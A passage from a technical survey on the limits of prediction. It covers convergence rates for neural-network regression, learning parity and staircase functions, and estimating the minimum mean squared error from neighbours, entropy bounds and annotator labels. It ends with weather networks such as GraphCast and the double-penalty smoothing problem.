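The figure of 1,000 is too optimistic because there are 19 functions to estimate. If their errors added up, we would need about 83,000 cases. Schmidt-Hieber's bound also contains a factor of (log n)³, which is about 1,450 at that sample size, although he thinks much of this factor comes from the method of proof. He suggests that large constants may explain why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples.

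The steps must also be smooth enough. Schmidt-Hieber lets step i have its own smoothness pᵢ and number of inputs tᵢ. A later step with a smoothness below one, such as a square root near zero, magnifies small errors in the earlier ones. The effective smoothness of step i is therefore

pᵢ* = pᵢ × (the product of min(p_l, 1) over all later steps l),

and the slowest step determines the rate, n^(−2pᵢ*/(2pᵢ*+tᵢ)). If all five layers in the example have a smoothness of ½, the first has an effective smoothness of 1/32. The rate is then n^(−1/33), and reaching 0.01 takes 10⁶⁶ cases.

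He also proved that, under mild conditions, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Some standard methods do much worse. For a curve applied to the sum of 20 inputs, with p = 1, a network can achieve a rate of n^(−2/3), while estimates built from wavelets, a fixed set of localised waves, cannot do better than n^(−1/11).

Schmidt-Hieber's proof required networks in which most weights are zero, without specifying which ones. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, obtained similar rates for ordinary networks, in which every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves that if the inputs vary together so that they lie on a lower-dimensional set, the dimension of that set replaces d in Stone's rate, and that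 a compositional structure can make convergence faster still.

### What gradient descent can find

These results describe the network with the lowest average squared error on the sample. In practice nobody can compute it, because the error has many local minima as a function of the weights. Developers instead use gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

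The guarantees for gradient descent are weaker. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, proved that a suitable deep network trained by gradient descent comes arbitrarily close to n^(−2p/(2p+d)), which is Stone's rate with all d inputs in the exponent. The network consists of many small networks side by side, so some of them are useful from the start, and gradient descent learns how much weight to give each one. The same rate holds if training changes only the output weights, so the proof does not require the network to learn any structure.

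Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, extended this to series whose dependence on the past decays exponentially, and to inputs that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. They write that nobody yet knows whether gradient descent can exploit a compositional conditional mean without an exponentially large network or exponentially many steps.

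Products of signs show why this may be impossible in general. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each a fair coin scored +1 or −1, and the outcome is the product of ten of them, but the forecaster doesn't know which ten. This product is a parity function, and it has a simple compositional form because it can be computed with nine two-input multiplications. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten inputs. Each observed case rules out about half of the wrong sets, so sixty cases will almost certainly leave only the right one.

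Gradient descent on squared error learns about the outcome from averages of the form E[Y·h(X)], where h depends on the current weights. The 17 trillion possible products are uncorrelated with one another, so for any function h, its squared correlations with them add up to at most one. For a typical product, the squared correlation is therefore at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. An average over n cases has a sampling variance of about 1/n, so detecting the correlation takes roughly 17 trillion cases. This calculation assumes new cases at every step, and methods that reuse data can sometimes do better.

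Such a difference is called a computational-statistical gap. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) defines it as a range of problems where the data are sufficient but no polynomial-time algorithm is known to succeed.

The same ten-input product can be much easier to learn if the outcome also contains simpler terms. Take

Y = X₁ + X₁X₂ + X₁X₂X₃ + …,

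continued up to the product of all ten. The network can detect X₁ from its correlation with Y. Once some units depend on X₁, it needs to find only one more input to detect X₁X₂, and so on. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) calls the largest number of new inputs needed at any step the leap. The leap is one for this sum and ten for the final product alone. The paper conjectures that the leap determines how hard a function is for a network to learn. It proves that methods limited to correlations need a number of operations that grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to the leap. A modified form of gradient descent achieves a similar power for some functions of this staircase type.

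Gradient descent also works well on many functions of a few hidden directions, the form that projection pursuit uses. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied noiseless outcomes that are a polynomial in a few unknown weighted sums of d Gaussian inputs. They proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn most such functions from a number of cases roughly proportional to d, which is close to the minimum for any method. An earlier proof for networks required about d² cases. For 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants, that is a million cases instead of a thousand.

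In this proof, the units do learn the structure. Early in training, each step multiplies a unit's weights by nearly the same matrix, which strengthens the hidden directions more than the noise. Zhang and colleagues stop training the hidden layer at an intermediate point, because noise still dominates the weights after too few steps, while after too many, all the units point in the strongest direction and the network misses the others. Their proof does not cover some staircase functions, in which certain directions become detectable only after the network has found others.

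The measure of error can affect how easy a hidden direction is to find. A direction u is easy to find if Y is correlated with u·x, but not if Y is correlated only with higher powers of u·x. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) reviews a lower bound for finding a single hidden direction: methods that use only correlations need at least on the order of d^(ℓ/2) cases if ℓ, the lowest degree at which the direction shows, is two or more. Transforming the outcome first can reduce this degree, and Zhang and colleagues note that a transformation can reduce it to two or less for every polynomial. A suitable error measure has the same effect. Neither helps with parity, because any function of a two-valued outcome is only a rescaling of it.

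*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) turns these results into a criterion under which extra layers help if each intermediate step leaves a simple signal that the network can detect in the data once it has learned the earlier steps. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that deep networks learn certain hierarchical functions from far fewer cases than any shallow network needs.

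Including the steps in the data also makes them visible. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, assumes that each training example comes with many labels, some simple and some complex. A picture of a car might also have labels for its wheels, windows and dark areas. If every complex label is a simple function of simpler ones, a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn them all from a polynomial number of examples, even if the labels aren't marked as simple or complex. In the parity example, recording the running products X₁X₂, X₁X₂X₃ and so on as labels would be enough.

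Daniely hypothesizes that the internet supplies huge numbers of these intermediate labels, which might explain much of the success of large language models. A typical forecasting data set has only one outcome and no intermediate labels. Without them, he thinks some of these functions are probably impossible to learn in practice. A cryptographic function, for example, is a composition of simple steps designed to leave no detectable signal.

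According to *Position* (2025), a deep network of moderate size can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. These include cryptographic functions, which are hard to learn from data, so a function's being compositional is far from enough to guarantee that a network can learn it.

### The reply from practice

Parity functions and codes are artificial, and many real conditional means seem to be simpler. In the typical task in Cheon and colleagues' benchmark, effects that each involve only one or two inputs accounted for nearly all of the forecast's variance. Such tasks do not require a network to find a hidden product of ten inputs.

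This evidence can't rule out such products, however, because the method used could have missed them, as it missed most of a simulated product of six inputs. For a parity of ten fair binary inputs, any ordinary method would give an R² near zero, just as it would for pure noise. A network's good results show that it has found useful structure, but the MMSE may be low even when the results are poor.

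Bauer and Kohler also compared their networks with other methods on simulated data. The networks did better when there were many inputs and the conditional mean had the assumed compositional form. This supports the theory for functions of that form, but it does not show how common such functions are in real data.

### Forecasting a dynamical system from its past

A conditional mean with only a few inputs can also be hard to learn if it is very steep. This happens in chaotic systems, where small differences in the present state grow quickly. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to forecast from analogs, past states of the atmosphere that resembled the present one. Alexander and Giannakis (2019), in *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Kernel Analog Techniques*, describe a modern version called kernel analog forecasting. To forecast an outcome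 a fixed time ahead, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the similarity between every pair of past observations and put the results in a table with n rows and n columns.
2. Find the table's leading eigenvectors. These are patterns across the past observations that tend to have similar values for similar observations.
3. Measure how strongly the outcomes recorded the chosen time later follow each pattern.
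4. For a new observation, calculate the value of each pattern from its similarity to the past observations, then add up the patterns with the strengths from step 3.

Like a kernel average, this smooths the outcomes of similar cases, and leaving out the weaker patterns removes much of the noise. Alexander and Giannakis proved that the forecast converges to the conditional mean as the record lengthens and the number of patterns grows. Their theorem assumes that the system is ergodic and that its long-run statistics do not change, and it gives no rate of convergence. The input is a fixed set of measurements, so Cover's problem of conditioning on an ever longer past does not arise.

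They tested the method on Lorenz's 1963 equations, a chaotic system with three variables, using 64,000 past observations. In one test the forecaster received all three variables as input, and in the other only the first. The equations contain no randomness, so the three variables determine the future exactly and the MMSE is zero at every lead time. All the forecast error in the first test is therefore excess error. With one variable, the MMSE is positive because the same value can occur in states with different futures.

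Even with all three variables, accurate long forecasts require an enormous record. In this system, small differences grow by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time, so after ten units a typical difference is more than 8,000 times as large. To keep the forecast equally accurate, the analogs must be 8,000 times closer to the present state. Because the states lie near a set of about two dimensions, finding analogs that close takes roughly 70 million times as many observations.

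The method can also estimate the conditional variance by forecasting the squared error in the same way. In both tests, these estimates agreed well with the actual errors.

### Models pretrained on many data sets

A pretrained tabular model learns from many data sets before an analyst applies it to a new one. It takes a whole table of past cases and the inputs of a new case, and returns a probability distribution for the new outcome. The analyst can use it without fitting any weights to the new table.

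Developers train such a model on large numbers of tables, many of them simulated. For each simulated table, a program picks a random rule, generates cases from it and hides some of the outcomes. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it gives to the hidden outcomes. Under this logarithmic loss, the best possible output is the conditional distribution of the hidden outcome given the table of past cases and the new inputs. The mean of this distribution is the conditional mean given the same information, and no other forecast from that information has a lower expected squared error on average over the simulated tables.

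In a simple example, each table contains three past outcomes and a fourth to forecast. Each table has its own true mean, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1, and the outcomes vary around it with variance 1. The best forecast is 0.75 times the average of the three past outcomes, because a high average is partly luck. Its expected squared error is 1.25, compared with 1.33 for the plain average. A network trained on enough of these tables will learn to approximate this rule. But if the true means in real tables have a variance of 9, the expected squared error of the learned rule rises to 1.75, while that of the plain average stays at 1.33.

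These models now outperform the best tree methods on real tables, as the *TabAbax* ratings of Kumo-Tabular and tuned LightGBM on regression tasks showed. The MMSE is the same for any two forecasts from the same inputs, so any difference in their expected squared error is a difference in excess error. The trees therefore had not reached the MMSE on those tasks. The ratings are based on how often a method wins, not by how much, so they do not show how close Kumo-Tabular came to the MMSE.

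These results are consistent with Stone's bound. A thousand cases with 20 inputs give a pretrained model no more information about small bumps in unpredictable places than they give any other method. The model does better on real tables because its training has biased it towards the kinds of rules that such tables tend to follow. In effect, the earlier tables provide an assumption about the form of m, which statisticians used to choose themselves when they fitted an additive or linear model. If a new table follows a very different kind of rule, the assumption can make the forecast worse, as in the example with three outcomes.

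Pretrained time-series models work the same way, with past values as the input and later values as the hidden outcomes. They are most useful when the new series is short. With Gaussian inputs, fitting 20 weights by least squares to 50 independent cases raises the expected squared error for new cases by about 69%, while a pretrained model can use what it learned from other series. Testing these models requires care because the training data may already contain the test series, or others that moved with it over the same period. The model's weights then contain information about the outcomes, so its measured error can fall below the MMSE for the past values alone.

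Pretraining does not solve Cover's dynamic problem either. Once training ends, the model is a fixed forecasting rule, and for every such rule there is a stationary ergodic series on which its forecasts can repeatedly be far from the conditional mean.

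## Measuring the bound without building a forecaster, 1998 to 2026

A forecaster's error on new cases is the MMSE plus an excess error, and a test result gives only their sum. If the best method has an R² of 0.30, the highest achievable R² could be 0.31 or 0.90. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that estimating the limit directly is useful in practice, because an algorithm already close to it is not worth improving. The MMSE may take less data to estimate than the conditional mean, because it is a single number, while the conditional mean has a separate value for every combination of inputs.

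Suppose X is one of a million equally common codes, and Y is 0 or 1. Either each code has a fixed outcome, with no pattern across codes, or a fair coin toss decides the outcome of each case. The MMSE is 0 in the first situation and 0.25 in the second. Among 10,000 cases, about 50 pairs will share a code. The two cases in each pair always agree if outcomes are fixed, and disagree about half the time if they are coin tosses. So 10,000 cases are enough to estimate the MMSE, although they include outcomes for only about 1% of the codes.

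But with a trillion codes, 10,000 cases would almost certainly contain no repeats, and the data would look the same either way. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) used a similar construction in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* to prove that no estimate of the MMSE converges at a guaranteed rate for all distributions, even if every outcome is 0 or 1. As with the conditional mean, a guaranteed rate requires a limit on how quickly m can change.

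### Comparing similar cases

Continuous inputs rarely repeat exactly, but some are nearly equal. If x and x′ are close, m(x) and m(x′) are nearly equal, and the outcomes differ mainly by noise. By the same reasoning as for Cover's factor of two, the average squared difference between the outcomes is then about twice the MMSE, so half of it estimates the MMSE.

The physicists Pi and Peterson developed a version of this method in the 1990s. *Estimating nonlinear regression errors without doing regression* (Pi and Peterson, 2014) describes a test on 2,000 simulated values from the Ikeda map, a chaotic model of laser light. They added noise with a standard deviation equal to 4.2% of the outcome's. Using the two relevant inputs, their method estimated this percentage at 4.4%, which implies a ceiling R² of 0.998. The best linear forecast from the same inputs had an R² of 0.22. The estimated ceiling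 fell to 0.34 when one of the inputs was left out.

In another test, they added noise to a whole series after generating it, so the past values used as inputs were noisy too. The estimate was then well above the variance of the added noise. The higher estimate is correct for a forecaster who sees only the noisy values, because noise in the inputs also raises the MMSE.

An analyst can use such estimates to choose inputs before fitting any forecast. Devroye and colleagues (2003) show with three jointly Gaussian inputs why it is not enough to rate each input alone. Their figures imply the following ceilings:

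| Inputs | Ceiling R² |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.08 |
| X₂ | 0.21 |
| X₃ | 0.75 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.95 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0.83 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.79 |

The two inputs that are weakest on their own, X₁ and X₂, form the best pair, and the two strongest, X₂ and X₃, form the worst. An analyst therefore has to estimate the MMSE for combinations of inputs, which means working in more dimensions.

### How the number of inputs returns

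The 2003 paper assumes that outcomes are bounded and that m has a bounded slope. One case can be the nearest neighbour of several others, which would give its noise too much weight. The estimate therefore reassigns neighbours so that each case serves exactly once, which at most quadruples the total squared distance between neighbours. With three or four inputs, the average error of the estimate then shrinks as n^(−1/2). With five or more, it shrinks as

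n^(−2/d).

The alternative is to fit a forecast to half the data and measure its error on the other half. With n cases and d ≥ 3 inputs, the error of this estimate shrinks only as n^(−2/(d+2)), because the estimate includes the fitted forecast's excess error as well as the noise. The table shows how many cases are needed to estimate the MMSE to within 0.01, with all constants set to one.

| Number of inputs | Fit a forecast and test it | Compare neighbours |
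|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 10²² | 10²⁰ |

With four or more inputs, comparing neighbouring points takes a hundredth of the data needed to build a forecaster, but with twenty inputs that is still far more than anyone has. Learning a function of this smoothness from noiseless data would give the same saving. Averaging over many pairs removes the randomness of the noise, but the points in each pair still have to be close enough for the conditional mean, m, to be nearly equal at both.

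Later papers simplified the method. The average product of a case's outcome and its neighbour's outcome is approximately E[m(X)²], because the two noise terms are independent. Subtracting this from the average of Y² gives an estimate of the MMSE. Devroye, Ferrario and colleagues proved in *Strong universal consistent estimate of the minimum mean squared error* (2013) that estimates of this type converge for every distribution with a finite variance, provided that ties in distance have probability zero.

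Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2018), in *A nearest neighbor estimate of the residual variance*, took the neighbours from a separate sample of the same size. If the outcomes lie between −L and L and the inputs have a density, the variance of their estimate of E[m(X)²] is at most

9L⁴/n.

This bound does not depend on the number of inputs. With L = 1 and 10,000 cases in each sample, the standard deviation is at most 0.03. But the bias is of order n^(−2/d) under their smoothness conditions, and with more than four inputs it can exceed the random error. If the constants are one, the bias is 0.16 for ten inputs and 0.40 for twenty. Estimates from different samples can therefore be close to one another but all far from the true value. Devroye and colleagues (2018) call the bias's dependence on the number of inputs inevitable under such general assumptions.

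The bias of half the squared difference can only raise the estimated MMSE, because (m(x) − m(x′))² is never negative. In the earlier example with 100 evenly spread inputs and 1,000 cases, the nearest neighbour is about 80% as far away as an average case. If m(x) equals the first input, the bias is about 0.8² = 0.64 times the variance of m. With a true ceiling R² of 0.50, the method would estimate about 0.18 on average.

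The 2018 paper also uses the estimate to test whether an input is useless. The analyst estimates E[m(X)²] with the input on one set of data and without it on another, and keeps the input if the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a threshold that shrinks as n grows. With enough data, the test gives the right answer, but with many inputs the threshold must be large to allow for the bias, so the test misses weak inputs.

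### A lower bound from training error

Neighbour estimates tend to exceed the MMSE, so they can't prove that it is large. Motivated by privacy, Diaz, Kairouz and Sankar (2021) derived a lower bound on the MMSE in *Lower Bounds for the Minimum Mean-Square Error via Neural Network-based Estimation*. If someone publishes blurred salary data, for example, a high MMSE for guessing gender from it means that nobody can guess gender well from that data.

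Suppose m belongs to Barron's class, with constant C. Some network with k units is then close to m, so its average squared error on the sample is close to the MMSE. The network that fits the sample best has an error at least as low. The smallest training error therefore cannot be far above the MMSE. For outcomes between −1 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

MMSE ≥ smallest training error − ε,

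where

ε = 2(1 + C)²√(2 log(1/δ)/n) + 4C²/k + 8C/√k.

With C = 1, a million cases, 10,000 units and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.10. If the outcome has a variance of 0.2, this correction alone raises the estimated ceiling R² by 0.5. A larger network has a smaller correction but also a lower training error, and with enough units it fits the sample exactly, which makes the bound useless.

The method also needs a value for C. Diaz and colleagues know of no way to calculate it for an arbitrary function, but they bound it when someone has added Gaussian noise to the inputs, as in their privacy application. They also assume that training finds the smallest possible error. If gradient descent stops at a higher error, the result may exceed the true MMSE, so it is no longer a valid lower bound.

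### From entropy to squared error

Information theory gives another lower bound. The entropy of a continuous outcome with density p is h(Y) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy, which is larger when the outcome is more spread out. The conditional entropy h(Y|X) is the average entropy of the outcome within groups of cases with the same X.

Among all distributions with a given variance v, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log(2πev). So within a group,

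h(Y|X = x) ≤ ½ log(2πe Var(Y|X = x)).

Now average over the groups. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average conditional variance is the MMSE. Therefore

h(Y|X) ≤ ½ log(2πe × MMSE),

and solving for the MMSE gives

MMSE ≥ e^(2h(Y|X)) / (2πe).

*Time-series Random Process Complexity Ranking Using a Bound on Conditional Differential Entropy* (2025) derives the same limit from the errors of an arbitrary forecast. Subtracting a forecast g(X) from Y does not change its entropy conditional on X, and removing the conditioning cannot reduce that entropy. The entropy of the forecast errors is therefore at least h(Y|X), which sets a lower bound on their variance. *Generic Variance Bounds on Estimation and Prediction Errors in Time Series Analysis* (Fang, Skoglund and colleagues, 2019) develops such bounds for arbitrary distributions and connects them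 with the Kolmogorov–Szegő formula, which gives the exact error for a Gaussian series.

The bound equals the MMSE only if the noise is Gaussian and has the same variance in every group. If the noise is evenly spread over an interval, the bound is 70% of the MMSE. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.1 in half the groups and 10 in the rest, the bound is the geometric mean of the variances, 1, while the MMSE is 5.05. If the noise is always +1 or −1, its entropy is minus infinity, so the bound is zero although the MMSE is 1.

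### Bernhard's bound on prediction gain

Mutual information, I = h(Y) − h(Y|X), measures how much X reduces the entropy of Y. Engineers often state accuracy as prediction gain, 10 log₁₀(Var(Y)/mean squared error), in decibels. Bernhard (1998), in *A tight upper bound on the gain of linear and nonlinear predictors*, showed that no forecast of a stationary series can have a gain above

6.02 × (I + Δ),

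with I and Δ in bits. Δ is the difference between the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as Y and the entropy of Y itself. Each bit of information can thus reduce the squared error by at most a factor of four.

The Δ term makes the bound loose for non-Gaussian outcomes. If Y is uniformly distributed over an interval and independent of X, then I is zero but Δ is 0.25 bits, so the bound allows a gain of 1.5 decibels, or an R² of 0.30, although the true ceiling is zero.

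Bernhard estimated the limit for well-known example signals and for load forecasting, which means predicting electricity demand. *The mutual information function as a preprocessing tool* also uses load forecasting as its example, and describes how to choose the most informative inputs before designing a forecasting method.

Hinrichs, Damara and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Maximum Prediction Gain of Short-Term Prediction on Sustained Speech*, applied the bound to speech, where better prediction allows stronger compression. Ordinary speech is stationary for only about 30 milliseconds, too short to estimate mutual information, so they asked five people to hold single sounds for several seconds. They cut the recordings into pieces of 10,000 samples and kept only the stationary ones, which left no recordings of "n". They also estimated the conditional mean by kernel regression, which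 came close to the highest possible gain in tests on artificial series.

For unvoiced sounds such as "f" and "s", a linear forecast was always within 0.3 decibels of the estimated maximum, so a nonlinear method could reduce the squared error by at most about 7%. For voiced sounds such as vowels, the linear forecast was also the best possible from one past sample. With two or more past samples, it was about 2 to 6 decibels below the maximum, so a nonlinear method might reduce the squared error by 37% to 75%.

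### Forecastability at different horizons

*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* calculates the mutual information separately for each number of steps ahead and calls the result a forecastability profile. If the forecaster states a full probability distribution and pays the logarithmic loss, mutual information is exactly the largest possible improvement over ignoring X. For squared error, it translates exactly into a ceiling when the variables are jointly Gaussian:

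ceiling R² = 1 − e^(−2I),

with I in nats, the units of natural logarithms.

The paper's main example is a monthly Gaussian series with a strong yearly pattern, in which the forecaster sees only the current month's value. One month ahead, the mutual information is 0.14 nats, which limits R² to about 0.24. At six months it is nearly zero. At twelve months it rises to 0.49 nats, which limits R² to about 0.6, and smaller peaks follow at 24 and 36 months. An analyst who stopped at the first horizon with no predictability would miss the yearly peaks.

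The ceiling R² dips at six months because the forecaster sees only one value. With the last thirteen values, the ceiling at that horizon is 0.64, because the data then include the value from twelve months before the target. For a stationary series, the ceiling given the whole past can't rise with the horizon, because a forecast made closer to the target can use all the data available to an earlier one.

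The paper also cites companion work on more than 42,000 series. Series with more mutual information between past and future tended to have lower forecast errors, with rank correlations from −0.41 to −0.72 for five of the six data frequencies. This suggests the measure is useful for ranking series by difficulty, but a rank correlation does not test whether the estimated ceilings are at the right level.

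### Estimating information in turbulent flow

Mutual information is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* recommends using at most three past values and at least 200 observations. With more inputs, estimating the mutual information can become as hard as building the forecast.

Turbulence is a difficult case because the inputs are whole velocity fields. In *Dimensionless learning based on information*, Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2025) prove that any model's error is at least e^(−I) times a constant that depends on the outcome's distribution and the measure of error. Here I is the Rényi information between the inputs and the outcome. Rényi information is a family of measures that includes ordinary mutual information, and they use the member that gives the highest lower bound. They define a model's efficiency as this bound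 divided by the model's error.

*Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán, 2025) used this theorem to choose inputs for predicting the friction of a simulated flow on the walls of a channel. The input was the fluid's velocity at points on a plane parallel to the wall. Even with 25 points for the velocity and 25 for the friction, a table that divides each variable into ten ranges would have 10⁵⁰ cells.

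They instead trained a neural network to distinguish real pairs of input and outcome from shuffled ones. The better the network can tell them apart, the more information the inputs contain about the outcome. By this measure, nearly all the useful information was in a plane near the wall, and a plane in the middle of the channel added nothing new. Separate forecasting networks gave consistent results. Their mean squared error, divided by the average square of the outcome, was 0.21 with the near plane, 0.83 with the middle plane and 0.21 with both.

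The method also detected joint effects. In a small test where the outcome was the sine of the product of two inputs, about 80% of the total came from the inputs jointly. In the channel, two components of the velocity near the wall gave errors of 0.32 and 0.26 separately but 0.19 together.

These results support the method's ranking of inputs, but not the value it calculates for the floor. With unlimited data, a network of this kind gives a lower bound on mutual information. If it misses part of the relationship, the estimated information is too low and the calculated floor is too high, so a better forecast's error might fall below it. The researchers had about 700,000 snapshots of the flow, far more data than most forecasters have. They also note that the results can depend on the choice of estimator.

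### Ceilings from repeated human labels

When several people label the same text, their labels are repeated outcomes for exactly the same X, so there is no bias from comparing texts that are only similar, however complicated the texts are. For a yes/no label coded as 1 or 0, half the squared difference between two independent annotators' labels is ½ if they disagree and 0 if they agree. The average of this quantity over texts is the MMSE for predicting a randomly chosen annotator's label, so if annotators disagree on 30% of texts, the MMSE is 0.15.

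A classifier can match annotators' labels more often than the annotators match each other, so their agreement rate is not a ceiling on accuracy. If 70% of people would label a text as angry, two people chosen at random give the same label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a classifier that always predicts the majority label is right 70% of the time.

When error is measured as the share of wrong answers, the floor is one minus the probability of the most likely label. That probability is hard to estimate from a few annotators. Suppose two labels are equally likely, so the floor is 0.5. Three annotators must split 3–0 or 2–1, and the larger group contains 75% of them on average. The floor estimated from the observed shares is therefore only 0.25 on average.

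Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much this matters for GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. The table shows error rates for seven broad classes of emotion.

| Quantity | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Floor from the observed shares | 0.258 |
| Floor after a standard correction for few labels | 0.391 |
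| Floor from the observed shares after removing estimated mistakes | 0.197 |
| Error of a widely available classifier | 0.388 |

About a third of the classifier's error seems avoidable if the limit is estimated from the observed shares, but the classifier seems to have reached the limit already if the estimate is corrected for few labels.

Inoshita also split each text's annotators into two groups, so that the labels used to estimate the floor were not also used to test the classifier. This left even fewer labels for estimating the floor, which was then between 38% and 103% of the classifier's error, depending on the method. A true floor cannot exceed 100% of the error, so Inoshita treats a higher figure as a warning that something is wrong with the estimate or the test. Some further settings gave lower figures, and the only claim that passed every check was that at least about 33% of the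 error is irreducible. The floor also varied widely with the estimator in data on offensive language and irony.

Whether to remove annotators' mistakes depends on what the forecaster is predicting. If Y is the label a random annotator actually gives, careless answers are part of the outcome and belong in the MMSE. If Y is the label the annotator would give after careful thought, careless answers make the estimated MMSE too high. In both cases, the limit applies only to the chosen annotators, labels and text. A forecaster who also knew who wrote the text, or who was labelling it, might do better.

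### Which way each method errs

| Method | Main source of error | Estimated ceiling tends to be |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a fitted forecast | Excess error counts as noise | Too low |
| Comparing neighbours | Differences in m count as noise | Too low |
| Training error minus a correction | The correction is generous | Too high, if C is known and training finds the smallest error |
| Entropy bound with exact entropy | The noise is not Gaussian or its variance changes | Too high |
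| Entropy bound with estimated information | The estimator misses information | Lower than with exact entropy, so the result can err either way |
| Few labels per item | Chance agreement looks like certainty | Too high |
| Careless labels | Mistakes look like real ambiguity | Too low for predicting careful labels |

The neighbour method can give a low ceiling either because the outcome is unpredictable or because the neighbours are too far apart. The entropy bound can give a high ceiling even when no better forecast exists. Together they can narrow the range, if the estimated information is reliable. For instance, if neighbours give a ceiling of 0.40 and the entropy bound gives 0.45, a forecaster who already has an R² of 0.40 has little left to gain, but if they give 0.05 and 0.90, the range is too wide to be of much use.

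With many inputs and few cases, the result is usually a wide range. Researchers who study stock returns therefore try to estimate how far a fitted forecast's R² falls below the ceiling, a difference called the limits-to-learning gap.

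## Weather models trained on squared error, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, neural networks trained on about forty years of global weather data have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead. The first of these networks learned by minimising squared error, so their target is the conditional mean of every temperature, pressure and wind on the map. Their average errors are low, but at long lead times their maps are too smooth and their storms too weak. An exact conditional mean would also be smooth, so more data and larger networks can't fully fix this. Developers have changed the measure of error, and many now train networks to produce samples from the conditional distribution instead of its mean.

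### Averaging over possible storms

Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 hectopascals (hPa) in one of ten places, all equally likely. The conditional mean is a smooth map with a drop of 2 hPa in each place, and its squared errors add up to 18² + 9 × 2² = 360. A forecaster who predicts the full drop in one place is wrong nine times out of ten, and then has a squared error of 20² where the storm occurs and another 20² where it was expected, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The expected total is 720, twice that of the smooth map. Forecasting no storm gives 400. The smooth map has the lowest expected squared error, although it shows a pressure pattern that will never occur.

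Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculated how much a forecast should shrink. Let the outcome have mean zero and variance 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ.

The squared error is smallest when s, the forecast's amplitude as a fraction of the natural amplitude, equals the correlation ρ. The error is then 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, the best amplitude is half the natural one and the error is 0.75. A forecast with the same correlation and full amplitude has an error of 1.0, no better than always forecasting the average.

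The same formula applies separately to each wavelength on the map. Small features become unpredictable first, so the correlation between forecast and truth falls fastest for them, and the network shrinks them most. Subich and colleagues tracked this in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that uses the two latest weather states to predict the state six hours later, which consists of about 86 million numbers. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the amplitude of the forecast closely followed its correlation with the truth throughout training. The network had therefore learned how much to shrink its forecasts, but it may not have been close to the MMSE, because the best scaling of a poor forecast follows the same rule.

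Smoothing also complicates comparisons with physics-based models, which simulate storms at full strength. If a full-strength forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with the actual weather, shrinking it toward the average lowers its squared error by 25%. GraphCast's developers therefore also compared forecasts after optimal blurring, and found that GraphCast's advantage was not just an effect of smoothing.

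### A loss that preserves amplitude

Subich and colleagues asked whether a single forecast could be sharp without an ensemble. If a wave has amplitude a in the forecast and b in reality, and ρ is the correlation at that wavelength, its squared error is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − ρ).

A network can reduce the second term by shrinking a. They replaced ab with the larger of a² and b²:

(a − b)² + 2 max(a², b²)(1 − ρ).

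Under the modified loss, shrinking the forecast below its natural amplitude no longer improves the score. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the loss is 1.25 at half amplitude and 1.0 at full amplitude.

They retrained GraphCast briefly with this loss, using about 26 GPU-days. In the original model's five-day forecasts, a quarter of the energy was missing at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more was missing at shorter ones. The retrained model kept realistic energy down to about 160 km, but its long forecasts had too much energy at shorter wavelengths. The reported improvement in "effective resolution" from 1,250 km to 160 km is based on these two limits, although the first was set by missing energy and the second by noise.

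The practical gain was clearest for tropical cyclones. Both versions of GraphCast predicted Hurricane Ian's position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm far too weak. Over the summer of 2022, the retrained version removed most of the extra weakening that the original had introduced, and its position errors were about the same.

The researchers grouped nine forecasts started at different times but valid for the same moment, and scored each group with the continuous ranked probability score, a measure for whole distributions that is explained below. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface five days ahead, the score fell from 84.3 to 80.5, where lower is better. The same amount of extra training on ordinary squared error lowered it to 82.1, so more than half of the gain came from training longer. The error of the group averages changed little, and short-range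 rainfall forecasts got worse. The method suits waves that vary independently and follow a bell curve, which the waves in rainfall do not, because rain is local and never negative.

### Ensembles as samples from the conditional distribution

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, each showing one way the weather might develop. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes an ensemble by running its physics-based model 50 times, with slightly different starting states and random disturbances during each run.

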